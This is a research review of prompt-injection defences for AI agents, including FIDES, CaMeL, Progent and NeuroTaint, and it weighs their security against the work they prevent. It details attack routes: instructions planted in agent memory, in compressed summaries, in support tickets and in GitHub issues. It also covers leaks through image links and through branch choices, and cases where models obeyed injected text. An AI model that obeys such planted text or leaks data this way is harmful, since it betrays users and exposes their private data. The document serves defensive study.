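In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) added a cryptographic signature and a record of who contributed to each message between agents. In a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, this cut the success rate of attacks through these messages from 31% to 2.8%. The tests used older models, including GPT-4o, and 50 versions of each type of attack.

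That result is hard to explain fully. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents three of the four types of attack they tested between agents. The fourth succeeded 28% of the time without the defence, and if signing had left it unchanged, the average across all four would have been about 7%. A signature shows only which agent sent a message. An agent that repeats a stranger's text will sign it too, so the receiving agent needs the record of earlier contributors and a rule for using it.

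### Instructions stored in memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions in a memory, a file or a database. An attacker's text can get into these notes and take effect days later, when nobody is looking at the message it came from. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with stored cross-site scripting, a web attack where a site saves an attacker's code and later sends it to another visitor's browser, which runs it.

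The researchers built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance, and ran them on five models. In the first session, the agent received a request containing the attack and could write to its stored files or memory. They then ended the session and deleted the conversation, keeping only what the agent had stored. In a new session, the agent received a harmless request.

On average, 41.9% of the attacks reached their goal. Xie and colleagues also measured each stage separately:

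| Stage | Average rate |
|---|---|
| The agent stored the attacker's content | 77.4% |
| The stored content entered a later conversation | 86.3% of those stored |
| It then changed what the agent said or did | 64.6% of those that entered |

Content in files that the agent loads at the start of every session always came back, while content that the agent had to search for came back about half the time. Attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences.

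The five models included GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but none of the leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The attacker's text also arrived in a request to the agent, so the rates might differ for text that an agent reads in a ticket. Even so, the gap between sessions weakened filtering. Four open-source filters caught between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks in the first session, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when the stored text reappeared.

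A stored note raises the same labelling problem as the customer's email in the tracker. The agent wrote the note, so a label based on the last writer would mark it as trusted. The program therefore has to save the original label with the note and restore it when the agent reads the note again. Fei and colleagues cite a proof by Yedidel Louck that once an agent has summarised the text, or a trusted tool has repeated it, no defence that relies on the memory's content or derivation history is reliable. This supports fixing the origin when the note is written.

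### When a long conversation is compressed

Labels can also disappear within a session. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the host has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 of these automatic summaries in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The host inserted each one as a message from the user.

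This matters for defences that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. Progent, for example, has a model turn the request into a list of permitted tool calls, which ordinary code then enforces. After compression, the latest "user" message is a summary that may contain text from emails and documents, and Progent can derive permissions from that summary.

In one test, the user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. The host then compressed the conversation into a summary, and the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, it allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). With a newer model writing the permissions, the rate was 59%. Progent never allowed the payment when it worked from the user's own messages.

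Progent normally derives its permissions once per session, which would avoid this failure. Fei and colleagues changed it to derive them for every request because the fixed permissions were too narrow for later work. Agents completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions with fixed permissions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent derived them for each request.

A better summary would solve only part of the problem. The newer models were good at recognising planted instructions, and flagged them in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. They rarely flagged a false account number, because it looks like any other account number. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any system that sees only text, with no record of who wrote it:

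*p*ʟ − *p*ᴀ ≤ TV(*P*ʟ, *P*ᴀ)

Here *p*ʟ is the probability that the system accepts a detail, such as an account number, from a legitimate record, and *p*ᴀ is the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. *P*ʟ and *P*ᴀ are the probability distributions of what the system reads in each case. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the two distributions can be told apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the attacker's records are indistinguishable from legitimate ones, the system must accept details from both equally often.

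CaMeL was less affected because it ties permissions to individual values. It still carried out the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking tests after compression, but in none when the researchers removed the planted text from the summary.

Fei and colleagues propose that the agent read the summary while the permission check reads only the user's own messages. The host puts a cryptographic tag on each of these messages as it arrives and copies them unchanged through the compression. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the check grants no permissions. In 40 AgentDojo tests that included an attack, seven attacks succeeded after compression without this protection, and none succeeded with it as long as the agent worked from the summary.

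The tags protect only what the user has said. If the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice lists, the permission check still has to rely on the notice, so the host would need a reliable record of who sent it.

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex on 15 October 2026. Its reviewing program, Guardian, checks the agent's consequential actions against what the user authorised, and now attributes summaries to the agent instead of the user. Fei and colleagues altered saved summaries to falsely record a payment request from the user. The earlier version approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases and the new one in none. But when they built their own version of this rule, an attacker could get past it if the agent could edit the saved session file. The cryptographic tags prevented this attack.

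FIDES should keep its label when a summary replaces the original text, since anything a model writes gets the label of everything it has read. But Microsoft lists "compaction-aware label decay" among the changes it is considering to make FIDES less restrictive. If a host relaxed the label because a summary had replaced the original email, it could mark the attacker's account number as trusted. Relaxing the label would be safe only if the program had also removed the outsider's data from the summary.

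### Tracing data after the agent has acted

When a label is lost, a company can try to reconstruct it from the agent's logs. *Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint, which does this after the agent has finished. NeuroTaint builds a graph of which sources reached which tool calls and saves it between sessions, along with the labels of any stored notes.

For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint first checks the call's arguments for content from an untrusted source, including rewritten content with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral. This second test can detect influence that leaves no text in the arguments, such as when a web page leads the agent to use a different tool.

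The test set, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, data from the source is meant to influence the sensitive call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. NeuroTaint missed two of the 30 scenarios that crossed between sessions or agents. FIDES could not connect a note to its source after the first session ended, because nothing had saved the label.

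The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because the team that built NeuroTaint designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was meant to detect. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests that its labels were not reaching the check there. In the other sixteen frameworks, it caught 108 of 160 flows, or about 68%.

NeuroTaint is an auditing tool and cannot stop a call. It can help a company find and delete a stored note that came from an outsider, but it cannot retrieve an email the agent has already sent. Its lowest recall was on Mem0, a framework for agent memory, where it found seven of the ten flows. Across the benchmark, it mostly missed flows in which agents had paraphrased the text several times. A label that travelled with the text from the start would not depend on recognising the text after it was paraphrased.

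## How much useful work do the restrictions cost?

A label that stays with a customer's text restricts every agent that reads the text. A developer's agent may have to stop and ask before it changes code or closes a ticket, even though very few people who write to a support desk are attackers. How much useful work this prevents depends largely on how often an agent has to read outside text to decide what to do next.

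### Why one ticket affects the whole run

A language model computes each new word from all the text in its conversation, so FIDES treats everything the agent has read as a possible influence on its next step. Once an outsider's text makes the conversation untrusted, nothing the agent reads later can make it trusted again. The restrictions therefore affect long tasks most. If one tool result in five contains an outsider's text, independently of the others, about 33% of conversations are still trusted after five results and about 11% after ten.

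An agent can also lose its trusted status by making a tool call it doesn't need. In one of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the user had named the channel, but the model requested a list of all channels anyway. Costa and colleagues report that this call lowered the integrity of the conversation.

FIDES reduces the problem by hiding outside text in variables, which works for as long as the main model can do without reading it.

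### Tasks that depend on what the text says

To find out how often that is possible, Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand into three kinds. The table gives the share of each kind in the four simulated environments, with a hypothetical support-desk example of each.

| Kind of task | Support-desk example | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steps are known in advance | Forward the latest ticket to a colleague | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
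| The steps are known, but a model must read or summarise text | Send the team a summary of today's tickets | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| The next step depends on the data | Deal with today's tickets | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

FIDES can handle the first kind with variables alone and the second with its quarantined model. In the third kind, the main model needs information from the outside text before it can continue.

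Ticket triage often belongs to the third kind, because one customer needs a refund, another needs a new password and another needs an engineer. If the company can list every outcome beforehand, the quarantined model can choose one from the list, and the main model receives only that choice. Costa and colleagues suggest this for email, with options such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message.

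Listing the steps in advance helps much less when the agent has to investigate. A bug report may mention an error that began after an update, so the agent reads the release notes, then turns to another team's service and its logs. Nobody could have listed those steps before reading the report. The developer in the Cursor demonstration wanted this kind of help with a Jira ticket.

Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks depend on the data in this way, so an agent's score on them is a poor guide to how well it would handle support-desk work. The banking and Slack tasks are a better comparison.

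### FIDES in the 2025 tests

The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them. The first three result columns are for GPT-4o, and the last is for o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers.

| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on | FIDES with o1, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
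| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

The policies stopped the basic agent from completing about half of its office tasks and more than half of its banking and Slack tasks. FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks in every area except travel.

Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as it discloses nothing private. The agent never discloses anything private in these tasks, so the policies did not block the basic agent. Hiding the text therefore had little benefit for FIDES, but GPT-4o still had to work with the variables. It mixed up their names and sometimes failed to consult the quarantined model when it needed to. Even without policy checks, FIDES completed only 50% of the travel tasks.

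The reasoning model, o1, handled the variables much better. In travel, FIDES rose to 68% with o1, compared with 75% for the basic agent under the same policies, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 7.

A better model cannot recover all of the lost work. Costa and colleagues expect FIDES with a perfect model to complete every task of the first two kinds, which make up 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks but only about 57% of those in banking and Slack. With o1, FIDES was already close to that level in banking and Slack. Many of the remaining banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES is meant to block these tasks, since whoever wrote the file would be directing the payment.

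The tests might understate what FIDES can do with such tasks, because Costa and colleagues tested it without the restricted answers, such as yes or no. They found these unnecessary for most of AgentDojo, but a support desk that sorts tickets into fixed categories would need them often.

However, GPT-4o's scores include some luck. A simpler agent that hid all untrusted text and could never read it still completed 43% of the travel tasks, all of which require reading such text. Some of these successes came from lenient scoring, and in others the agent recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings or reviews. With o1, the same agent completed 2% of the tasks.

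Whether FIDES appears to raise or lower task completion also depends on the agent it is compared with. Costa and colleagues emphasise that it scored 8 points higher than a basic agent under the same policies with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1. That comparison is useful to a company that has already decided to enforce the policies. For a company with an unprotected agent, adopting FIDES with those policies would lower the average score across the four environments from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o, or from 84% to 61% with o1.

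FIDES also takes longer and uses more tokens, because each question to the quarantined model adds a step. The test version asked one question and made one tool call at a time, and its designers had not tried to make it efficient.

### CaMeL with newer models

In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much useful work agents lose with CaMeL, using five models. They ran it without security policies, so their figures cover only the loss from fixing an agent's plan in advance. A company that added policies would probably lose more.

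One of their two benchmarks, AssetOpsBench, covers the maintenance of industrial equipment. A coordinating agent divides each task among four specialised agents, and a language model judges the result. In one task, the user asks which sensors on a cooling machine could help detect an overheating compressor. The coordinator's plan has one agent list the machine's sensors and another pick the relevant ones, with a second attempt if the second agent reports an error. The planning model could write this whole plan before seeing any sensor names.

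Peters-Gill and colleagues left out 29 tasks that nobody could have completed, mostly because the data didn't exist. The table covers the other 112 tasks and the 97 ordinary tasks of MultiAgentDojo. Each cell shows the share completed without CaMeL, then with CaMeL on each agent, then with multi-CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents.

| Model | AssetOpsBench | MultiAgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
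| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% → 67.9% | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% → 79.5% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% → 48.2% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% → 50.9% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% → 26.8% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points across all five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Protecting the messages as well lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two.

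Individual models differ widely from these averages. The 13.4-point loss is the average of 21.4 points for Fable 5 and 5.4 for GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1 lost a further 16.1 points when the messages were also protected, while two models did slightly better with the extra protection, probably by chance. With 112 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less, but acknowledge exceptions. One is Fable 5, which lost more on AssetOpsBench than GPT-4.1 did.

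A fixed plan can also produce a wrong answer instead of no answer. On AssetOpsBench, a specialised agent sometimes could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The coordinator had written its program before it received the reply, so it could continue without detecting the substitution.

MultiAgentDojo shows a larger loss of useful work for most models. GPT-4.1 completed less than half as many tasks when each agent used CaMeL. GPT-5.5's task completion fell by 20.6 points with multi-CaMeL. None of the benchmark's attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.5 without protection, so multi-CaMeL could only make that model safer against attacks the benchmark doesn't contain.

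Fable 5's 52 refusals make its result harder to interpret. CaMeL lowered its score by 15.5 points across all 97 tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%, a difference of only three tasks.

The refusal count is also hard to reconcile with the scores. Fable 5 completed 67 tasks without CaMeL, so it can't have refused 52 of the 97 in that arrangement. Peters-Gill and colleagues may have counted a task as refused if the model declined it in any of the three arrangements, but they don't explain the discrepancy. If refusals became more common under CaMeL, leaving those tasks out would understate how much useful work CaMeL prevents.

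### Two studies that found a much higher cost

Two other 2026 studies reported much lower scores for CaMeL. Chang and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6-Luna on their 40 rewritten office tasks, each containing an attack, and it completed 11 (27.5%). On the same tasks, a filter that uses a language model to remove suspected instructions kept the score at 90%.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 tasks in a simulated office, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. Across five models, agents completed 95.3% of the ordinary tasks with no defence and 13.3% with CaMeL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best under CaMeL, completing 21.1%.

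Several differences could explain why Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much smaller loss. One is that they had switched off the policies. Zhang and colleagues required important values, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from fields they had labelled as trusted.

The tasks also differ in what the agent must do with the data it reads. In one marketplace case, a buyer says a camera is much slower than advertised, and the seller disagrees. The user asks the agent to read both sides' evidence, decide the dispute and arrange any refund. The decision depends on text written by two people with money at stake, so a strict rule about trusted values could block it even when both are honest. CaMeL completed 5.8% of the marketplace tasks, compared with 23.2% of those in the software project. The sensor question on AssetOpsBench involves no comparable conflict, because the agent only looks things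 up and reports them.

The tool descriptions may matter just as much. Peters-Gill and colleagues had given CaMeL's planning model the output format of every tool, which it needs to write its program. Zhang and colleagues describe the policies and trust labels they wrote for CaMeL but no similar work on output formats. If the planning model had to guess the formats, many plans would have failed for a reason a company could fix by documenting them.

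Less of the gap is due to weaker models. Zhang and colleagues used models that completed nearly all the tasks when they could plan as they went, although writing a whole program in advance is harder. CaMeL's score was still low when Chang and colleagues used a recent model that had completed all 40 of the original tasks under attack with no added defence.

The attacks in Chang and colleagues' test are probably not the main reason either, because in Zhang and colleagues' study CaMeL completed 13.9% of tasks under attack, almost the same as without one. Chance could account for some of the difference, since 11 successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 43%, but even 43% is far below GPT-5.5's 73.2% on MultiAgentDojo.

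CaMeL's low score on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in Zhou and colleagues' comparison with ELBA, supports the same conclusion. The smaller losses on AssetOpsBench are therefore a reasonable guide for agents that look up information through well-documented tools, but not for agents that settle disputes or act on what strangers write.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how other kinds of defence affect ordinary tasks. Agents completed 98.5% of these tasks when the user's request was repeated after each tool result, and 98.0% when a filter removed suspected injections. Progent's model-written permissions reduced completion to 74.9% overall and to 43.6% for office tasks. Limiting permissions can therefore also prevent much useful work when a program has to work out the right limits for each task.

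### Narrowing the taint

Agents lose some useful work because the restrictions treat everything a model has read as an influence on what it writes. An agent could avoid part of this loss by choosing more carefully what it reads. Costa and colleagues suggest telling the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan the policies allow. For example, if a user asks for a password reset link, the agent could search only emails from trusted senders. Enforcement remains just as certain because ordinary code still checks every call, but this approach helps only if the trusted sources contain what the agent needs.

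Siddiqui and colleagues developed a way to find which messages mattered to a particular answer. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the program looks for a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar response. The model then generates a new response from that set alone, and the new response takes only the labels of those messages.

Suppose an agent has read a customer's ticket and a colleague's list of engineers on duty, and the user asks who is working tonight. The agent needs only the list to answer, so the program can leave out the ticket and label the answer as trusted. If the ticket had hijacked the agent, the model would probably answer differently without it, and the program would have to keep the ticket and its untrusted label.

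A ticket the agent happened to read no longer restricts everything it does afterwards. The loss of certainty is fairly small because the model writes the final response without seeing the omitted text. However, that text may have influenced which messages the program kept, and the new label does not record this influence. Siddiqui and colleagues said their method could work in agents but did not test it there.

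RTBAS, a system from Zhong and colleagues, applies the idea to agents and asks the user for approval only when it cannot establish that a tool call is safe. It estimates influence in two ways. One uses the model's attention, which is the weight it gives each earlier word when producing a new one. The other has a language model judge which earlier text mattered.

Fewer approval requests would help, because people quickly stop reading them. But the label then depends on an estimate of which text is relevant, and that estimate can be wrong. If the program removes text it considers irrelevant before the model acts, a mistake mainly leads to a worse answer. If it keeps the text and only drops the label, an outsider could steer an action that the program treats as trusted.

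These methods help most when an agent has read outside text that it didn't need. They can't help much when a user asks the agent to deal with today's tickets, because the tickets determine what it should do, and an accurate measure of influence would show this.

For such tasks, a company could instead change the label on the text. Costa and colleagues mention running a document through an injection detector and marking it as trusted if it passes, so the agent could read a ticket and act on it freely. They warn against weakening the guarantees too much by relying on detectors and models. Attackers could again benefit from rewording a ticket until the detector passed it.

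## Which of the published chains would each design have stopped?

Published evidence covers only a few combinations of attack and defence. Microsoft has analysed how labels would stop the GitHub attack, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that removing one tool would stop a simplified version of it. Willison judged that Supabase's read-only mode would have blocked the write into the attacker's ticket. Four of the demonstrations also show a model, or a filter in front of it, failing to stop the attack.

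The table marks these verdicts as "published" or "observed". The others are inferences from the designs' stated rules, and nobody appears to have tested them on the original set-ups.

| Chain | Resistant model | Limited permissions | Labels checked before each action | Plan fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk to Jira to Cursor | Observed: Cursor refused some versions of the ticket and obeyed others | Stops the theft if the agent can't open files with secrets, or can't send data out by any route, including ticket comments | Stops it if the ticket still counts as outside text | Stops it, but the agent may be unable to fix the bug |
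| Jira Service Management | Depends on the model ignoring the customer's instructions every time | Stops it if ordinary code limits the agent to that customer's records | Stops it if the ticket's label lists the customer as a reader | Stops the extra search of internal data if the support task follows a known routine |
| Supabase | Depends on the model treating the ticket only as data | Published: read-only mode blocks the write. A role that can't read the token table would also work | Stops it if the token table counts as private and the customer counts as a reader of the ticket | Stops it, because listing the latest tickets takes one query |
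| GitHub | Observed: Claude 4 Opus obeyed the issue | Published: removing the pull-request tool once the agent reads an issue stops it, but also stops legitimate pull requests | Published: an agent that has read outside text and private data may not post publicly. Depends on the host enforcing labels | Stops it if the user wants a summary. A request to fix the issues is hard to plan in advance |
| ServiceNow | Observed: the built-in protection was on and failed | Stops it if the summarising agent can't bring in the stronger one, or if a person reviews and refuses the change | Stops it if labels pass between agents and the ticket's owner counts as a reader | Stops it if agents send each other instructions and data separately |
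| EchoLeak | Observed: Copilot's classifier missed the email | Stops it if answers can't load images through any service that passes data on | Stops it if the policy covers answers and treats that service as public | Not by itself, because the data left in the answer |
| Rovo document | Depends on the model ignoring instructions in the guide | Stops it if the agent has no tool that opens web addresses and its answers load no outside images | Stops it if web addresses may contain only public data | Stops it if the agent can plan the work without reading the guide |
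| Rovo link | Little help, because the text arrives as the user's request | Limits the damage, whoever wrote the request | Outside the guarantee, because the system trusts the user's message | Outside the guarantee, because the plan carries out the attacker's request |

The Supabase attack is the easiest one for a fixed plan to stop. The developer asked only for the latest tickets, so the agent could have written its single query before reading any of them. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, suggests that monitoring could also have caught the attack, because no normal support task reads the table of access tokens. An alert might come too late to keep the tokens secret, but the company could still replace them.

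EchoLeak is the hardest case for a fixed plan because the attack needs no step that the plan lacks. To answer an employee's question, the plan would search the mailbox and the company's files and give the results to the quarantined model. That model would read the attacker's email alongside the private material and write an answer containing an image whose address carried the stolen data. A label policy that treats links to unapproved websites as public channels would help only if the approved list left out the Microsoft service that carried EchoLeak's data.

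Fixed permissions are weakest when the agent's job is to write to outsiders. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a restricted environment permits email, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible email. Labels and capabilities can distinguish that email from a legitimate one because they record where the contents came from. A service desk agent could then answer the customer without copying internal records into the reply.

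### GitHub: outside text, private data and a public page

In Microsoft's analysis, the issue from the public repository makes the agent's context untrusted, and the file from the private repository makes it private. A context with both labels may not post to a public channel. The agent can read the issue and the private file, but the program blocks the pull request that would publish the file's contents.

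Unlike GitHub's scan for credentials, this rule would have protected the owner's salary, because the label covers everything in the private repository. Much ordinary work also needs no approval under this rule. According to Microsoft, an agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without asking the user.

The protection still depends on the host enforcing the labels. The original demonstration used Claude Desktop, and if Claude Desktop ignored the labels, the attack would still have gone ahead.

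Dongol examines a blunter rule, which takes away the agent's pull-request tool as soon as it reads an issue. Dongol judges the rule by comparing the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys outside text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

In simplified form, let *O*(*s*, *a*) be what the attacker sees when the user's private data is *s* and the attacker supplies text *a*. Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be what the attacker sees with the reference agent. For any two possible values of the private data, *s*₁ and *s*₂, relative security requires that:

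if *O*(*s*₁, *a*) ≠ *O*(*s*₂, *a*) for some *a*, then *R*(*s*₁, *b*) ≠ *R*(*s*₂, *b*) for some *b*

Suppose a user wants the agent to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who obtains the calendar through an injected instruction learns nothing extra, because they could have sent a genuine request. The attacker would learn something extra if the instruction obtained a password reset code, which no genuine request would have produced.

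In Dongol's model of the GitHub attack, the plan reads the owner's private data and an issue, then shows the owner a summary. The reference agent never opens a pull request, so the attacker sees nothing. The real agent follows the instruction injected into the issue and publishes the private data, so it fails the test. Once the restriction removes the pull-request tool, the agent passes for every plan that uses these tools and every injected instruction that calls the pull-request tool. Dongol checked the proof of this result with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

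The proof is weaker evidence about the original attack than it may seem. Claude Desktop chose each step as it went along, whereas the theory covers only agents with a plan fixed in advance. In the model, the agent has already read the private data as part of its plan, while the real agent fetched it by following instructions in the issue. Dongol also notes that the restriction would block a legitimate pull request, which the agent might need if the owner had asked it to deal with the issues. The test for relative security cannot detect this problem because the reference agent works under the same restriction, so even an agent that could do nothing would pass.

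Both rules stop the theft, but they block different work. Microsoft's rule lets an agent read a stranger's issue and then open a public pull request if it has read nothing private. Dongol's rule forbids the pull request even then. This makes Dongol's rule better at stopping a stranger who wants to post something misleading, but Microsoft's is more practical for an agent that fixes bugs in public code.

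The restriction also has to take effect no later than the agent's first contact with outside text. In one of Dongol's small test cases, the agent reads an outsider's email and then a secret, and only afterwards loses its ability to send messages, so it can follow the injected instruction before the restriction starts. Blocking messages after the email but before the secret still leaves a gap, because the agent may already hold private data from earlier work.

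### Zendesk to Jira: whose text is the ticket?

The same label policy can stop the attack on Cursor or allow it, depending on how the company labels the Jira ticket. If the support desk marks the customer's email as untrusted and the Jira integration keeps that mark, then after the agent reads the ticket and finds the access token, its context is both untrusted and private. Microsoft's rule for the GitHub case would then block the web request to the attacker's address.

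Suppose Jira labels the ticket by where it is stored, so the customer's words get the same label as a colleague's. The context would then be trusted and private, and a policy that permits deliberate releases from trusted contexts, such as Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages, would let the token out.

A company can rely less on this one label by checking confidentiality every time, even when the context is trusted. Microsoft suggests such a rule for tools that only read data but contact outside systems, which the agent may call only if everything it sends is public. An access token is private, so the program would refuse a web request containing it even if the ticket had the wrong label.

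That rule does not cover the other way data can leave, in which the two-way link passes a comment on the Jira ticket to the customer. To block this route, the policy has to count the customer as one of the comment's readers. A list of Jira account holders would omit the customer, so the company also needs to know how its integrations share data.

A lost label affects the two planning designs differently. FIDES uses labels to decide what to hide from its planning model, so if the ticket counts as trusted, the model reads it and can follow its instructions. CaMeL's planning model sees no tool results, so the ticket could not add a search for secrets or a web request to the plan, even if Jira had recorded an employee as its author. However, CaMeL's policies rely on the recorded origin, so they would still wrongly treat any value taken from the ticket as coming from that employee.

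This gives CaMeL an advantage in a company whose integrations often lose the author's name. But its fixed plan may lack the steps needed to investigate the bug, so CaMeL, the safest design for this chain, would probably also complete the least of the developer's work.

### The Rovo link: when the attacker supplies the request

Neither FIDES nor CaMeL would have stopped RovoBlast, which put the attacker's text into the user's own chat box. FIDES would have labeled that text as trusted at the start of the conversation, and CaMeL would have carried out a plan based on the attacker's instruction.

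Each design's guarantee applies only after the application has identified the user's request, so neither guarantee has been broken. Dongol's proofs depend on a similar assumption, because a trusted planner turns the user's request into the plan.

The application could avoid the problem by recording where the text came from. Costa and colleagues allow other labels on the first messages where appropriate, so text from a link could start as untrusted and become trusted only once the user has read and confirmed it. FIDES could then block consequential actions from the first step. CaMeL would have to wait for the confirmation, because until then it would have no trusted request to plan from.

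Some of the other protections still work if the application trusts the text from the link. A database role grants the same permissions even when the request appears to come from the user. A confidentiality rule that applies even in trusted contexts would also keep private data from unapproved destinations, but it would sometimes block the real user from sharing a file on purpose.

### Harm that stays within the plan

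An attacker can also do harm without adding a tool call or sending private data to a forbidden place. The simplest example is a false summary, which FIDES can label as untrusted but cannot correct.

A wrong value in a permitted field can cause more immediate damage. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that has to settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item. The refund should be $899.99 according to the platform's order record, but $1,074.99 according to the buyer's evidence. Because the user asked for a refund, a fixed plan will include the refund call, and only a check on where the amount came from can prevent the overpayment.

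A person can provide that check if they approve the exact action. Dongol compares two kinds of approval for an agent that sends replies by email. If approval covers the next use of the email tool, an injected instruction can make the agent send a different message first, which uses up the approval. If approval covers the exact text, the agent can send only what the user approved. This guarantee covers only the contents of the messages, so an attacker who can measure their timing may still learn a little about the private data. Approving the exact text also relies on the user to notice a wrong amount before approving it.

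Outside text can also steer an agent towards one of the plan's existing branches, and the choice of branch may reveal private information. Dongol gives an abstract example based on CaMeL's tags. A quarantined model reads the user's private notes together with an attacker's text and gives an answer, and the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on that answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes the tag check, but the number sent can depend on the notes.

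Explicit secrecy, the property FIDES enforces, permits this kind of leak. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent it by also tagging a value with the conditions that led to it, but Dongol leaves the proof that this works for future work. Each such message carries only one bit, so the leak matters more for a yes-or-no secret, such as whether a company plans to make an acquisition, than for a long document.

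A refusal can reveal information too. In another of Dongol's examples, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. An attacker who can see an error message or a security log learns the setting from whether the program refused the call. He recommends that refusals not reveal what the agent tried to send. The person who approves actions needs those details, so a company should show them to that person but keep them out of replies to outsiders.

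### What happens when attackers tamper with the task

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this remaining harm. In its 90 cases, the attack changes a decision the agent already has to make, such as the size of a refund, a contributor's access level or the contents of an email. In most earlier tests, the attack tries to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's request.

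They define an attack by who has authority over a decision, not by how the text is worded. A buyer may give the reason for a refund but may not decide how much the platform pays. A false reason is therefore misinformation from a source entitled to answer the question, while buyer text that sets the amount is an attack because it influences a decision that belongs to someone else. Each user request names the record or procedure that should settle the question, so the agent can find the right answer.

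The researchers wrote up to three versions of each attack for each of six kinds of false belief. One version might demand a larger refund, another might invent a rule that requires it, and another might misstate what the order record says. This gave 1,343 attacks, plus one per case that combined several reasons. Each of five models faced all 1,433 under each defence:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
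|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| A filter that removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| Progent, with permissions written by a model | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL, with policies on important values | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

Progent's result shows that a list of permitted tools does little to stop an attack that uses one of those tools. In a closer study of two models, Progent blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents attempted. A call's amount or recipient often comes from data the agent finds during the task, so a policy written beforehand may have no correct value to compare it with.

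The filter did much better, but its success depended on the attack's content. Attacks that used instructions to pursue a different outcome succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for those that used a false claim about the current situation. A false claim looks more like ordinary evidence than an instruction does, so tests that use only instructions will make a filter look safer than it is.

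CaMeL had by far the lowest attack rate, but it also completed the fewest tasks. The two results are hard to separate, because an agent that stops before issuing a refund can't issue the wrong one. If CaMeL had only prevented about six in seven of the tasks that agents could otherwise complete, and left the rest as vulnerable as before, the attack rate would have fallen from 17.0% to about 2.4%. The actual rate was 1.3%, which suggests the policies also prevented some attacks in tasks the agent could still perform.

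The same rough calculation gives different results by type of work. In the software project, CaMeL's lower completion rate alone would predict an attack rate of about 5.6%, but the actual rate was 2.2%. In the marketplace, it would predict 0.8%, and the actual rate was 0.9%. The marketplace result is therefore no evidence that CaMeL did more than stop the agent from completing tasks. The calculation assumes that attacks succeed equally often on the tasks CaMeL can and can't complete, which may not be true.

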